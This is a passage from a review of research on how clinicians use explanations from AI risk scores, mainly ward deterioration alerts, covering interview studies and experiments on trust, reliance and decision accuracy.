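The harm depends on what the nurse does next. If she examines the whole patient, as most of the 14 said they would, she will find the low blood pressure whichever list she sees, but she may find it later if she has five other patients waiting and starts with the top reason.

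Some clinicians may look at the list only when they disagree with the alert. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one clinician would open an explanation only if the predicted risk differed from their own estimate. When such a clinician agrees with an alert, they don't read the list, so a misleading one does no harm but also goes unnoticed. They read the reasons when they are in doubt, which is when a convincing false reason could do the most damage.

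The clinicians accepted conflicting lists as long as the alert was accurate, but a nurse can't check whether an alert is accurate when it fires. Rahman and colleagues included only correct alerts because they wanted to know whether a flawed explanation would lead clinicians to dismiss a good prediction. That is a sensible question, but most real alerts are false, so the study leaves out the most common case.

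A list of reasons might be most useful when an alert is false. If the top reason is a breathing rate of 42 but the patient is breathing normally, a nurse can count again and correct the record. The interviews provide no evidence about whether clinicians would use a list this way, and the nurse who would take an alert seriously despite a poor explanation might not do so. That attitude protects patients who are deteriorating but does not reduce the work caused by false alerts.

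### Agreement as a test of accuracy

Clinicians who use a live system also judge it by whether its predictions match their own assessments. For *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight nurses, eight doctors and a physician assistant at two hospitals in the United States. The clinicians had used CONCERN, a tool that predicts patient deterioration, for one to six months.

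CONCERN estimates risk from nurses' records, because nurses who are worried about a patient chart differently. Staff see a green, yellow or red circle for each patient. Clicking the circle opens an explanation that shows the relative importance of five kinds of input: what the nursing notes say, how often nurses write them, how often they measure vital signs, how often they comment on those measurements, and which drugs they give.

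Many of the clinicians wanted to know which one value had turned the circle yellow or red. Schwartz and colleagues point out that in many models no single value does this. The same can be true even of a simple sum like NEWS. The invented patient scored 7, and the score would still have been high enough for an urgent review if any one of the three changes that raised it had not happened.

Clinicians trusted CONCERN more when its colour matched their impression of the patient and less when it didn't. One nurse said that a green circle on a patient she was concerned about could hurt her trust. But a tool that always matched clinicians' impressions would earn their trust and give them no new information. Some of the agreement is also built in, because the score uses the nurse's own charting. The same nurse thought she could use a red circle as evidence that a patient needed an intervention. A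 doctor who heard about both her concern and the red circle might mistake them for independent evidence.

Some nurses had changed how they charted, or said they would, to make the score match their view of the patient. Charting this way could make the model less accurate, because it was trained on the records of nurses who weren't trying to influence it.

The explanation can help readers recognize some of CONCERN's false alerts. One doctor had seen a yellow circle caused by heavy charting for reasons unrelated to deterioration. If "vital sign frequency" were at the top of the list, a reader who knew why the staff had taken so many readings could spot the problem.

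In Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany compared three explanations of the same prediction from a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. Twelve of the 15 ranked a SHAP bar chart first, mainly because they could read it quickly. Ten said it agreed with their clinical experience. One cardiologist would have guessed the top input, a blood marker of strain on the heart called NT-proBNP, without the chart.

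Nine of the 15 also commented favourably on the SHAP chart as a source of information about the prediction's accuracy. A SHAP chart doesn't show whether a prediction is accurate, because it divides right and wrong predictions among the inputs in the same way. The clinicians saw only one case, so they could not have discovered this by comparing charts.

### What staff want to see

Other studies asked more directly about content and layout. In *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two Brisbane hospitals who used Q-ADDS, a vital-signs score much like NEWS. Butler, Doubleday and colleagues (2025), in *Be Really Careful about That*, showed 15 experienced doctors and nurses prototype screens with eCART scores.

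Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020), in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, held three focus groups with 21 doctors and nurses from a children's intensive care unit in Pittsburgh. In their framework, designers first establish who will read an explanation, when, where and why, then decide what it should contain and how to present it. Intensive care staff have little time and want to check a prediction about one patient, so Barda and colleagues chose SHAP explanations of single predictions and made five versions for the groups to criticise. The model predicted death in hospital from 146 inputs.

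Trends came up in all of these studies. A registrar in Brisbane explained that some patients always have a fast pulse, but that a newly fast pulse is a worry. One doctor in Butler's study would pay less attention to a patient whose score was high but falling. Ten of the 14 clinicians in Rahman's study wanted trends in vital signs and other useful data instead of routine facts such as length of stay. That complaint is serious for the Brisbane model, because length of stay often topped its SHAP lists.

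An importance list shows a trend only if the model's inputs measure change or the software compares the patient's current values with earlier ones. Clinicians also want to know how old a result is, but a contribution of +0.1 looks the same whether the blood sample is from this morning or yesterday. One doctor liked the idea of greying out laboratory results from the day before.

Clinicians also asked for the measured values and something to compare them with. A German heart failure nurse thought the SHAP chart lacked only normal ranges. In Pittsburgh, staff used a table of the actual values to make sense of inputs like "creatinine has risen by more than 0.35 since its minimum". They also wanted to see the average risk, because a predicted risk of 40% is more alarming if the usual risk is 2%. SHAP software already has a similar number and only needs to display it.

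Normal ranges and contributions can contradict each other on the same screen. The title of Butler and colleagues' paper comes from a doctor's reaction to the idea of marking each result as high or low while also showing how much it contributed to the score. Hospital software already flags abnormal results with colour and bold type, and the doctor warned that stressed staff wouldn't switch to a second scheme. For example, the earlier patient C's normal breathing lowered the predicted risk by 0.3, so it would have the longest bar even though it wasn't flagged as abnormal.

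Another participant in Butler's study described a patient with a heart rate of 84 whose haemoglobin had dropped from 9 to 6 overnight. That heart rate is normal, but it worried the clinician because the heart should beat faster after so much blood loss. A model that hadn't learned this combination would count the heart rate as a sign of lower risk. A list that accurately reported the model's reasons would repeat the mistake, but the clinician could at least see what the model had missed.

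The Pittsburgh staff wanted less to read, so they preferred one entry for each measurement, such as blood pressure, with the individual inputs available on request. Grouping the inputs also makes the display more accurate because it avoids splitting credit among them. But groups can be too broad. Butler and colleagues' first screens had separate scores for sepsis and for body systems such as breathing and circulation. A doctor predicted that a surgeon who saw a high cardiovascular score would simply call a cardiologist. The later screens had a single general score.

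### Causes that staff can change, and what to do next

Many clinicians want to know which reasons for an alert they can act on. A doctor in Butler's study pointed out that nobody can change a patient's age, but low blood pressure from shock is treatable. A nurse gave the example of a critically low potassium level, which calls for potassium. An importance list can help with this if the display separates fixed facts like age from measurements that treatment might improve.

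A measurement that staff can change may not be the cause of the problem. Experienced nurses in Brisbane wanted their colleagues to look for simple causes first, such as a badly fitted oxygen mask or a patient who needs help to sit up. An importance list would show only that oxygen saturation is low, so the nurse would still have to go to the bedside to find the badly fitted mask.

Lists can also leave out the treatment that explains a reading. The Pittsburgh staff pointed out that a low consciousness score can cause a high predicted risk but means little if the patient is sedated. A doctor in Butler's study recalled a patient who was sent home because a colleague saw an oxygen saturation of 100% and didn't know the patient was on extra oxygen. Showing saturation and extra oxygen side by side would have helped more than ranking them.

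Haas and colleagues tested counterfactual explanations, which list small changes to the inputs that would lower the predicted risk, and so seem to address what staff can change. Some of the cardiologists liked them as a guide to treatment. Others pointed out that they can't directly change NT-proBNP, and one feared that a colleague might give a blood transfusion because a higher haemoglobin level lowered the predicted risk. As with the ventilator's tidal volume, changing a value the model uses does not necessarily help the patient.

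A junior doctor in Brisbane had a safer use for "what if" questions. After accepting one abnormal value as normal for a particular patient, the doctor wanted to see what the score would be without it. Single-patient permutation does nearly the same thing by replacing the value with values from other patients. Letting the doctor type in the replacement would be easier to understand and would take one calculation.

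The clinicians disagreed about whether an alert should suggest a diagnosis. A nurse in Rahman's study wanted the screen to show that the pattern looked like sepsis. A junior doctor in Brisbane would use a sepsis prediction to justify taking blood cultures. But a nurse educator there had watched colleagues become obsessed with sepsis when the patient had something unrelated. Blythe and colleagues recommend that when the diagnosis is uncertain, the software shouldn't suggest one before somebody has examined the patient.

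A list of measurements is less likely than the word "sepsis" to cause this kind of tunnel vision, but most doctors will still think of sepsis if the top three are high temperature, fast pulse and low blood pressure. The Brisbane clinicians wanted predictions to help them form and test ideas about what was wrong, so the order of the list could influence even a doctor who would never treat it as a diagnosis.

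Importance lists don't include a next step, so hospitals have to add one, as the Royal College of Physicians does with its table of responses to each NEWS2 total. One doctor in Schwartz's study wanted that kind of rule for CONCERN. A senior doctor in Rahman's study would let a tool determine which patients to see first, but not which drug or dose to give.

### Where nurses and doctors differ

| Study | Nurses | Doctors |
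|---|---|---|
| Barda and colleagues | A short, fixed display; warnings of changes; facts that help them act or justify calling a doctor | A display they can explore; help with deciding whom to see first and how sick each patient is |
| Blythe and colleagues | Advice on how to respond to each score | The probability of a specific event |
| Schwartz and colleagues | Whether they were charting correctly for the score | Comparisons with familiar tools, such as a radiology report |

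Most of these differences arise because nurses and doctors do different jobs. In Brisbane, nurses receive the alerts and decide whether to call someone, while doctors respond to the calls. Nurses might get more from "breathing rate up from 18 to 24, oxygen started at 13:00" than from a bar chart, because they can read it out over the phone. The doctor who responds may want the chart and the laboratory results behind it.

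The explanation can also affect how nurses and doctors talk to each other. Junior staff in Brisbane found that a score made it easier to ask a senior colleague for help. A junior doctor in Rahman's study was less happy about this and thought that such tools become "bargaining chips", because people trust data more than intuition. If a list is misleading, the nurse who reads it could therefore pass the error on to a doctor who hasn't seen the patient.

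The nurses in Brisbane wanted advice on how to respond, but experienced nurses there complained that their colleagues followed the rules without thinking. Some staff failed to act on their own suspicions because the score was below the threshold. Blythe and colleagues suggest leaving room for judgement, but it isn't clear how a hospital could give new nurses firm advice without also encouraging them to wait for the score to reach the threshold.

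They also found that not everyone understands even a simple score. Nurses trained in Q-ADDS still felt that nobody at the hospital understood how it produced its scores. NEWS could have the same problem, since its points column is an exact explanation only for people who know how to read it. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024), another interview study, found that clinicians want background information about a model as well as its predictions and explanations.

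All of these comparisons use small groups, with seven or eight people from each profession in Brisbane. Butler and colleagues decided that their 15 participants were too few to compare roles.

### Clinicians who did not ask for details

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) reports an 18-month study of a development team in Norway. The team's tool estimated the risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from three-minute videos of infants, so it wasn't a ward alert. The developers first asked clinicians what explanations they would need to trust the tool, but the clinicians couldn't say, even when shown mock-ups. The team then gave them predictions without explanations and watched what they asked for.

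For the first infant, the model's prediction matched the clinicians' assessment, and nobody asked for anything more. For the second, the model put the risk at 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried and one asked to see what the model had detected in the video. The developers responded with a graph of the predicted risk for each five seconds. For the third infant, the clinicians used the graph to see that the predicted risk was higher in the last half-minute. They watched that part again and noticed a clenched fist, which they considered harmless without other signs.

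The model estimated a 76% risk for the eighth infant, but the clinicians thought the risk was low. The specialist first asked what she had missed. She watched the video again and scored the infant's movements with a standard assessment, on which the infant did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to watch the child more closely.

The developers had expected the clinicians to want SHAP or something similar, and one developer was surprised that none did. The graph shows where to look but not why the model rated a movement as risky, and the clinicians judged the movement themselves. On a ward, the equivalent would be a chart that marks when the predicted risk rose, next to the readings from that time. This would be harder for a junior nurse to use, because she may lack the experience to interpret it.

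The case involved three clinicians and nine infants, and the team showed the clinicians each prediction only after they had decided on treatment. Clinicians can usually make a confident diagnosis only when a child is one to two years old, so the three clinicians' trust in the tool isn't evidence that its predictions were right.

The Norwegian experience is also a reason to be careful with the other interviews. If clinicians can't say what they need before they have used a tool, some of what they ask for when shown a mock-up will be guesses. For example, six of Rahman's 14 clinicians wanted information about the certainty or possible bias of a prediction, but none of the 17 clinicians who used CONCERN asked for a measure of certainty or accuracy. When the interviewer suggested an accuracy figure, they agreed it would help.

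Interviews are a good way to find out which displays people like and where they get confused. Six of the 15 German participants, for instance, read three alternative scenarios as a sequence in time, a mistake a designer can fix with a better label. But a clinician who likes a chart may not make better decisions with it. Schwartz and colleagues saw no tendency to overreliance (following a model's output when it is wrong), but their evidence was clinicians' self-reports. *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, a study of critical care nurses, warns that nurses' answers about scenarios don't show how they would act with real patients. To measure performance, researchers need to record what clinicians decide with and without an explanation, including when the alert is wrong.

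## Experiments on whether explanations change clinical decisions

Many experiments that compare decisions with and without explanations use vignettes, in which clinicians decide on written patient cases. The results are easy to misread because the studies measure four different things: whether clinicians like the explanation, whether they trust the model, whether they accept its advice and whether they decide correctly.

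Clinicians' understanding, trust, reliance and performance can each change without the others. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. A doctor can distrust a model and still follow it at the end of a long shift. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, note that most evaluations measure understanding, trust and performance. They excluded 84 of the 274 healthcare papers they checked in detail because those papers had no evaluation with users.

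Two studies from one Italian project show that clinicians can rate an explanation highly and still make poor decisions. The project's model predicts whether a patient with COVID-19 needs to be in hospital. For *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians gave their opinions of SHAP and two other kinds of explanation. In a thesis on the same project, Orlowska also recorded what clinicians decided. They rated SHAP the most helpful and the easiest to understand, and they followed the model's advice 86% of the time, although only half of its predictions were correct. If both figures cover the same decisions, clinicians followed wrong advice in at least 36% of them.

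### Why a fair test needs wrong advice

In a hypothetical experiment with 20 cases, the model's advice is right in ten and wrong in ten. Each decision is yes or no, so a clinician who rejects wrong advice decides correctly.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | All advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
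| Explanation X | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 14 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Explanation Y | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Explanation X makes clinicians follow the model more often whether or not it is right, so acceptance goes up and accuracy stays the same. Explanation Y helps them tell good advice from bad. If a study measured only acceptance, X would look better and Y would appear to have no effect. X and Y would be indistinguishable in a study that used only the ten cases where the model's advice was right.

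The effect of explanation X also depends on how many alerts are false. If 80 of 100 alerts on a ward were false, X would lower the number of correct decisions from 60 to 48. This count makes X look worse than it is because it weights all mistakes equally, and failing to help a deteriorating patient is far worse than making an unnecessary visit. But a hospital would still want to know about the extra visits before buying the system.

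### SHAP and a clinical explanation for blood orders

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) describes a vignette experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. For each case, they made a decision, saw the system's recommendation and decided again. The recommendation appeared as the result only, the result with SHAP, or the result with SHAP and a clinical explanation. Each form had six vignettes, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour one form.

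The researchers measured acceptance as the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the recommendation that a clinician moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final decision} - \text{first decision}}{\text{recommendation} - \text{first decision}}$$

If a doctor would order 2 units of blood unaided, sees a recommendation of 6 and then orders 4, the weight is (4 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.5. The weight is 0 if the doctor ignores the recommendation and 1 if the doctor adopts it.

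| Average score | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust (out of 40) | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (out of 40) | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Every measure in the table improved with SHAP and again with the clinical explanation. Satisfaction was low in the first column because that version gave no explanation. Clinicians also felt more confident using the system with the fullest version, averaging 3.49 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for the result only. They found none of the three versions complicated.

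Responses varied widely by seniority and department. Faculty doctors, the most senior group, gave the bare result a weight of only 0.34, which rose to 0.57 with SHAP. Among residents, the weight rose from 0.51 to 0.59 with SHAP. Both groups reached 0.73 with the clinical explanation. In surgical departments, the weight hardly changed with SHAP (0.48 to 0.50), and the rise to 0.58 with the clinical explanation could easily be due to chance. Among emergency doctors, it rose from 0.43 to 0.69 with SHAP and to 0.83 with the clinical explanation.

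The researchers do not list accuracy among their outcomes, so the experiment is evidence that explanations persuade clinicians but not that they improve decisions. More acceptance is good only if the recommendation is better than the doctor's first idea. If the patient in the example needed 3 units, the doctor would order 4 with a weight of 0.50, one too many, and nearly 5 with a weight of 0.73.

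In a similar test of acceptance that included nurses, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022, *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*) found that a system's advice influenced healthcare providers more when it came with an explanation.

### Clinicians and deliberately wrong advice

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 clinicians read written cases of depression and chose an antidepressant for each. Some cases came with a recommendation and one of several kinds of explanation, and some of the recommendations were wrong. A choice counted as correct if it agreed with a panel of experts. Overall, the recommendations didn't make clinicians significantly more accurate. When a wrong recommendation came with a brief explanation that was easy to understand, clinicians were less accurate than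 they had been on their own. Ward alerts that list three measurements may carry the same risk, because such a list is also brief and easy to understand.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested 86 intensive care doctors on 16 cases each. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the case, they saw the patient's data alone, the doses other doctors had given, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with an explanation. The recommendations changed what the doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation didn't change their prescriptions further. Nicolson and colleagues point out that there was also no correlation between how useful the doctors said the explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them.

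*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the same group, measured where 19 intensive care doctors looked while making prescribing decisions in a simulation suite. The doctors made decisions before and after they saw a safe or an unsafe AI recommendation with explanations. They looked longer at the unsafe recommendations, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong. But they didn't look longer at the explanations, even though a designer would want them to turn there for help.

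The largest of these experiments is also the closest to general hospital medicine. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. Each judged up to nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some vignettes came with predictions from a standard model, and others with predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one biased towards heart failure in patients with obesity. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used. For a biased model, the heatmap highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician could in principle have caught the mistake.

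Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and that gain could be due to chance. This result weakens the argument that explanations protect patients from bad models. The explanations were reasonably faithful and the model's faults were gross, yet most clinicians who were misled without the heatmap would probably have been misled with it.

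More recent work suggests that expertise offers some protection. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes an experiment in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care doctors and members of the public diagnosed pictures of skin lesions. Some saw only the AI's diagnosis, and others also saw an explanation written by a language model. For members of the public, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.6% without an explanation and by 21.1% with one. Right advice helped them more with an explanation. Like explanation X, the text increased their reliance on the AI whether or not it was right.

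The doctors were harder to persuade. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the diagnosis alone and by 17.7% with the written explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, their confidence matched their accuracy better with the explanations. On a ward, that could be useful even if the first decision stayed the same, since a nurse who knows she is unsure can ask a colleague.

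### Nurses with an early warning tool

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) ran the experiment that most resembles the use of ward alerts, reported in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. They tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses on ten historical intensive care cases, presented as remote patient monitoring. Participants always saw the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI-generated percentage for the risk of an emergency, AI annotations that highlighted the relevant data, both, or neither. They then rated how concerned they were about the patient, on a scale up to 10.

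AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports an experiment that included cases where the algorithm did well, was mediocre or was badly wrong. The researchers scored participants on how well their ratings separated emergencies from other patients. Participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

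A fall of more than 100% is possible because the gap between the ratings can become negative. Suppose that without AI a nurse gives emergencies an average of 7 and other patients an average of 4, a gap of 3 points. A fall of 100% closes the gap, so the ratings no longer distinguish the two groups. After a fall of 120%, the gap is −0.6, which means the nurse is slightly more worried about the other patients than about the emergencies.

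Adding annotations to the percentage made no significant difference. Annotations without a percentage helped and hurt in the same ways as the predictions, but less. The researchers had expected the annotations to matter more. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo describes the risk percentage, shown as a solid red bar, as an indicator "that swept everything else away". Participants followed it even when the annotated data didn't support it.

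Some of the cases the algorithm got wrong were easy for nurses working alone, but nurses who saw its misleading predictions got them wrong too. The researchers' follow-up analyses suggest that this happened because participants couldn't reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, not because they were lazy or deliberately left the work to the AI.

This is strong evidence that a risk score can outweigh the reasons shown beside it, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be on a real ward. Most participants were undergraduates, and the largest losses came from cases where the algorithm was most misleading, which may be rare. Experienced nurses might resist a bad score better, as the doctors resisted bad advice about skin lesions. The researchers doubt this because they have found that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an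 AI's mistakes.

### Ten clinicians and fetal age

Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Each judged 65 images without help, 65 with a model's estimate, and 65 with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of the model's training images, roughly as a clinician might say that a fetus looks like one they saw at 30 weeks.

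The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate. It fell to 14.3 days when they also saw the explanation, but this further drop could be due to chance. Their confidence rose both times, even though the explanation did little to improve accuracy. Their reported trust in the model, if anything, went down after they saw the explanations.

The researchers also classified each estimate by whether the clinician relied on the model and which of the two was closer to the truth. Reliance is appropriate if the clinician relies on the model when it is closer, or doesn't when it is further away. Overreliance means relying on the model when it is further away, and underreliance means not relying on it when it is closer. Suppose the true age is 200 days, the clinician's estimate is 180 and the model's is 190. Moving towards 190 is appropriate, even though the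 model is wrong. This definition suits a ward score because a predicted risk of 40% is never simply right or wrong.

Appropriate reliance went from 65.8% to 69.2% with explanations, again within the range of chance. Underreliance was more common than overreliance once the clinicians had explanations, and they would have done better to copy the model, whose average error was 9.4 days. So the danger is not always too much reliance. (The task was unusual, since sonographers normally measure a fetus and don't estimate its age by eye.)

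The explanations affected individual clinicians very differently. One agreed with the model 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them, while another's agreement dropped from 97% to 69%. Those who said the explanations had helped tended to improve, unlike the intensive care doctors in the 2023 prescribing experiment. But nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age, experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital couldn't use those facts to decide which staff should get explanations.

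### Confidence scores in breast cancer diagnosis

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 professionals, mostly radiologists, sorted breast ultrasound images into healthy, benign or malignant. They classified ten images alone, then ten with each of four versions of an AI system that was 81% accurate. The first version gave a diagnosis, the second added probabilities, the third marked the suspected tumour, and the fourth also showed which marked areas the system was more or less confident about.

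More explanation didn't significantly change how mentally demanding the task felt. Stress rose in every version with added information, but the rise was statistically significant only in the version that marked the tumour. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so fatigue or practice could account for some of these results.

The researchers' main conclusion is that high confidence, meaning a probability of at least 90%, substantially increased trust and lowered accuracy because clinicians followed the AI too readily. Their figures support this poorly. Trust rose by 0.10 points with high confidence, which was not significant (p = 0.169). The clear effects occurred with low confidence, when trust and agreement fell and clinicians took longer.

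The result for accuracy may come from a misprint. The paper reports a drop of 0.015 with high confidence as significant (p = 0.020), but a much larger drop of 0.087 with low confidence as not significant (p = 0.675). These figures imply standard errors, which measure the imprecision of an estimate, of about 0.006 and 0.21. The two standard errors are almost equal for trust, agreement and time, and swapping the p-values for accuracy makes them almost equal there too, at about 0.036 and 0.037. If the paper printed the p-values the wrong way round, the significant drop in accuracy occurred when the AI's confidence was low, as would be expected if the AI was wrong more often in those cases. The study would then provide no evidence that high confidence caused overreliance.

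### An interactive system for kidney patients and pregnancies

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested AICare, a system in use in several departments in China. It shows a patient's predicted risk over time, a ranked list of the measurements behind the latest prediction, a comparison with other patients and a summary written by a language model. The importance scores come from a form of attention. Attention methods did little better than random choice in Hardt and colleagues' ratings of alert explanations.

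Sixteen clinicians, including two nurses and a few trainees, each assessed ten real cases, five with AICare and five from a plain summary of the records. The nephrology clinicians estimated the risk that a dialysis patient would die within a year, and the obstetrics clinicians estimated the risk of premature birth. The researchers deliberately included cases that the model had got wrong.

With AICare, clinicians reported a lower mental workload (42 out of 100, against 47 without it) and more confidence (3.71 out of 5, against 3.29). Both differences were statistically significant. Clinicians spent about the same time per case with and without it.

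The researchers compared accuracy only for the eight clinicians at one hospital, who each judged five cases with AICare and five without it. They were right in 25 of 40 decisions (62.5%) without it and 29 of 40 (72.5%) with it, which was not a significant difference. The five senior clinicians improved from 14 correct to 20 out of 25, while the three junior ones fell from 11 to 9 out of 15. The juniors' decline is only two decisions, too few to conclude that explanations help experts and mislead beginners. The model alone got eight of the ten cases right, a little better than the clinicians who used it.

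Screen recordings may support this difference. Senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as juniors and moved more often between the past trend and the current readings. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as senior clinicians testing the model's logic and juniors relying on its summary. Only three juniors had usable recordings, so this too is a hypothesis for a larger study.

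AICare can't isolate the effect of explanations, because clinicians received the prediction, the charts, the list and the written summary together. The improvement in workload might come entirely from the graph of past results, which a hospital could provide without AI. The higher confidence is also a mixed result, because if accuracy didn't improve, clinicians became surer of decisions that may have been no better.

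### From these tasks to a ward alert

None of these experiments tested permutation importance. The closest is *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), which compares SHAP with Occlusion-1, a method that removes one input at a time and records how the prediction changes. Single-patient permutation works the same way but replaces each input with values from other patients. Members of the public and medical students said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more than SHAP. When the researchers separated content from format, the only clear advantage was for Occlusion-1 as text over SHAP as a chart, so the participants seem to have preferred words to charts. The researchers measured comprehension and trust, so the results don't show whether either method leads to better decisions.

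In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026), 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians each completed eight assessments of whether they could understand the SHAP values for a sepsis test and would find them useful. These assessments don't show whether SHAP would change how they treat a patient.

Predictions usually change decisions much more than explanations do. Researchers have found this with sonographers, nursing students and intensive care doctors, using quite different explanations. It is probably also true of ward alerts, where the alert interrupts the nurse and the reasons are in smaller print below it. Ward clinicians can also be enthusiastic about an explanation that makes no difference to what they do.

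The effect sizes in these experiments don't carry over to wards, because researchers choose how often the advice is wrong. Half of the AI predictions in Jabbour's vignettes came from the biased model, whereas most ward alerts are false. Nurses with alert fatigue already doubt the alerts, while participants in an experiment are new to the system. Overreliance may therefore be a smaller problem on wards than in experiments, and ignoring true alerts may be a larger one.

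Vignette experiments also differ from ward alerts in which mistakes an explanation can help catch. In a vignette experiment, the AI can wrongly classify a sick patient as safe, and the clinician can read the explanation and disagree. A ward system that misses a deterioration sends no alert, so staff have no explanation to check. Unless the hospital displays scores and reasons all the time, explanations can only help staff identify false alerts and understand true ones.

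A nurse can check a listed breathing rate at the bedside, but nobody can check a heatmap that way. Even when the reading is correct, the list may not be faithful to the model. The experiments on transfusion, nurses and AICare didn't compare faithful lists with misleading ones for the same prediction, so the harm from rankings distorted by correlated measurements is still unknown.

### The objection to reliance studies

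Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) criticize experiments like these, including their own earlier work, in *Over-Relying on Reliance*. They argue that trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task are poor measures of whether a system helps clinicians.

They argue in part that reliance takes more forms than accepting or rejecting a recommendation. A doctor may accept the recommended drug but change the dose, or follow the recommendation only because the case is urgent. The weight of advice can measure partial acceptance of a number, but it can't capture a nurse who ignores the score and checks the patient's oxygen mask because the explanation listed saturation.

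They also point out that experiments often give the AI an unrealistic role. In these studies, clinicians typically review a case, sometimes give a first opinion, and then see the prediction. On a ward, an alert may reach a nurse who is busy with another patient and hasn't thought about this one for an hour. It may also arrive after she has already called the doctor, when neither the alert nor its explanation can change much.

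Their broader objection to the studies of wrong advice is that the AI's task is usually only part of what the clinician is trying to do. They criticise Jacobs and colleagues, among others, for showing that wrong recommendations mislead clinicians without considering what would happen next. Wrong advice can prompt a test or an earlier follow-up that helps the patient anyway. The objection applies well to ward alerts, because a nurse who believes a false alert usually goes to the bedside, where she can discover that it is false. A participant in a vignette experiment can't check the patient and is marked wrong.

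Explanations may also have benefits that these experiments don't measure. Clinicians use them to justify decisions to colleagues or to talk to patients. If a list of reasons helps a junior nurse persuade a doctor to come ten minutes sooner, an experiment that scores only her own estimate of the risk won't detect that benefit.

The objection is convincing about what vignettes leave out, but their results are still worrying. Going to the bedside corrects a false alert only if the nurse has time to go and keeps an open mind when she gets there. A falsely reassuring score is more dangerous because it gives her a reason not to go. In the Ohio experiment, misleading scores made participants misjudge emergencies they could have recognised without them. Artificial conditions can also make clinicians look better than they are, because participants work in a quiet room without interruptions.

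Sivaraman and colleagues still want researchers to measure reliance, but to choose the behaviour they care about first and then make the setting as realistic as possible. For ward alerts, researchers could send nurses true and false alerts about simulated patients, with and without reasons, while the nurses have other work to do. They could then record how soon the nurses go to the bedside, what they check first and whether they call for help.

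## Alert systems in use: what they display and how patients fared

Many hospital alerts come with no reasons. *Information displays for automated surveillance algorithms of in-hospital patient deterioration* (2023), a review of research from 2009 to early 2022, found 61 different displays. Twenty-four were simple alerts that showed a line of text and none of the patient's data. Forty-eight of the 61 displays used well-accepted scores such as NEWS, so at most 13 used a less familiar algorithm and might have needed a list of reasons.

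van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems*, examined 12 newer systems that hospitals have put into use. Half use logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Most of the others use decision trees. Only two development teams gave transparency as a reason for choosing their algorithm.

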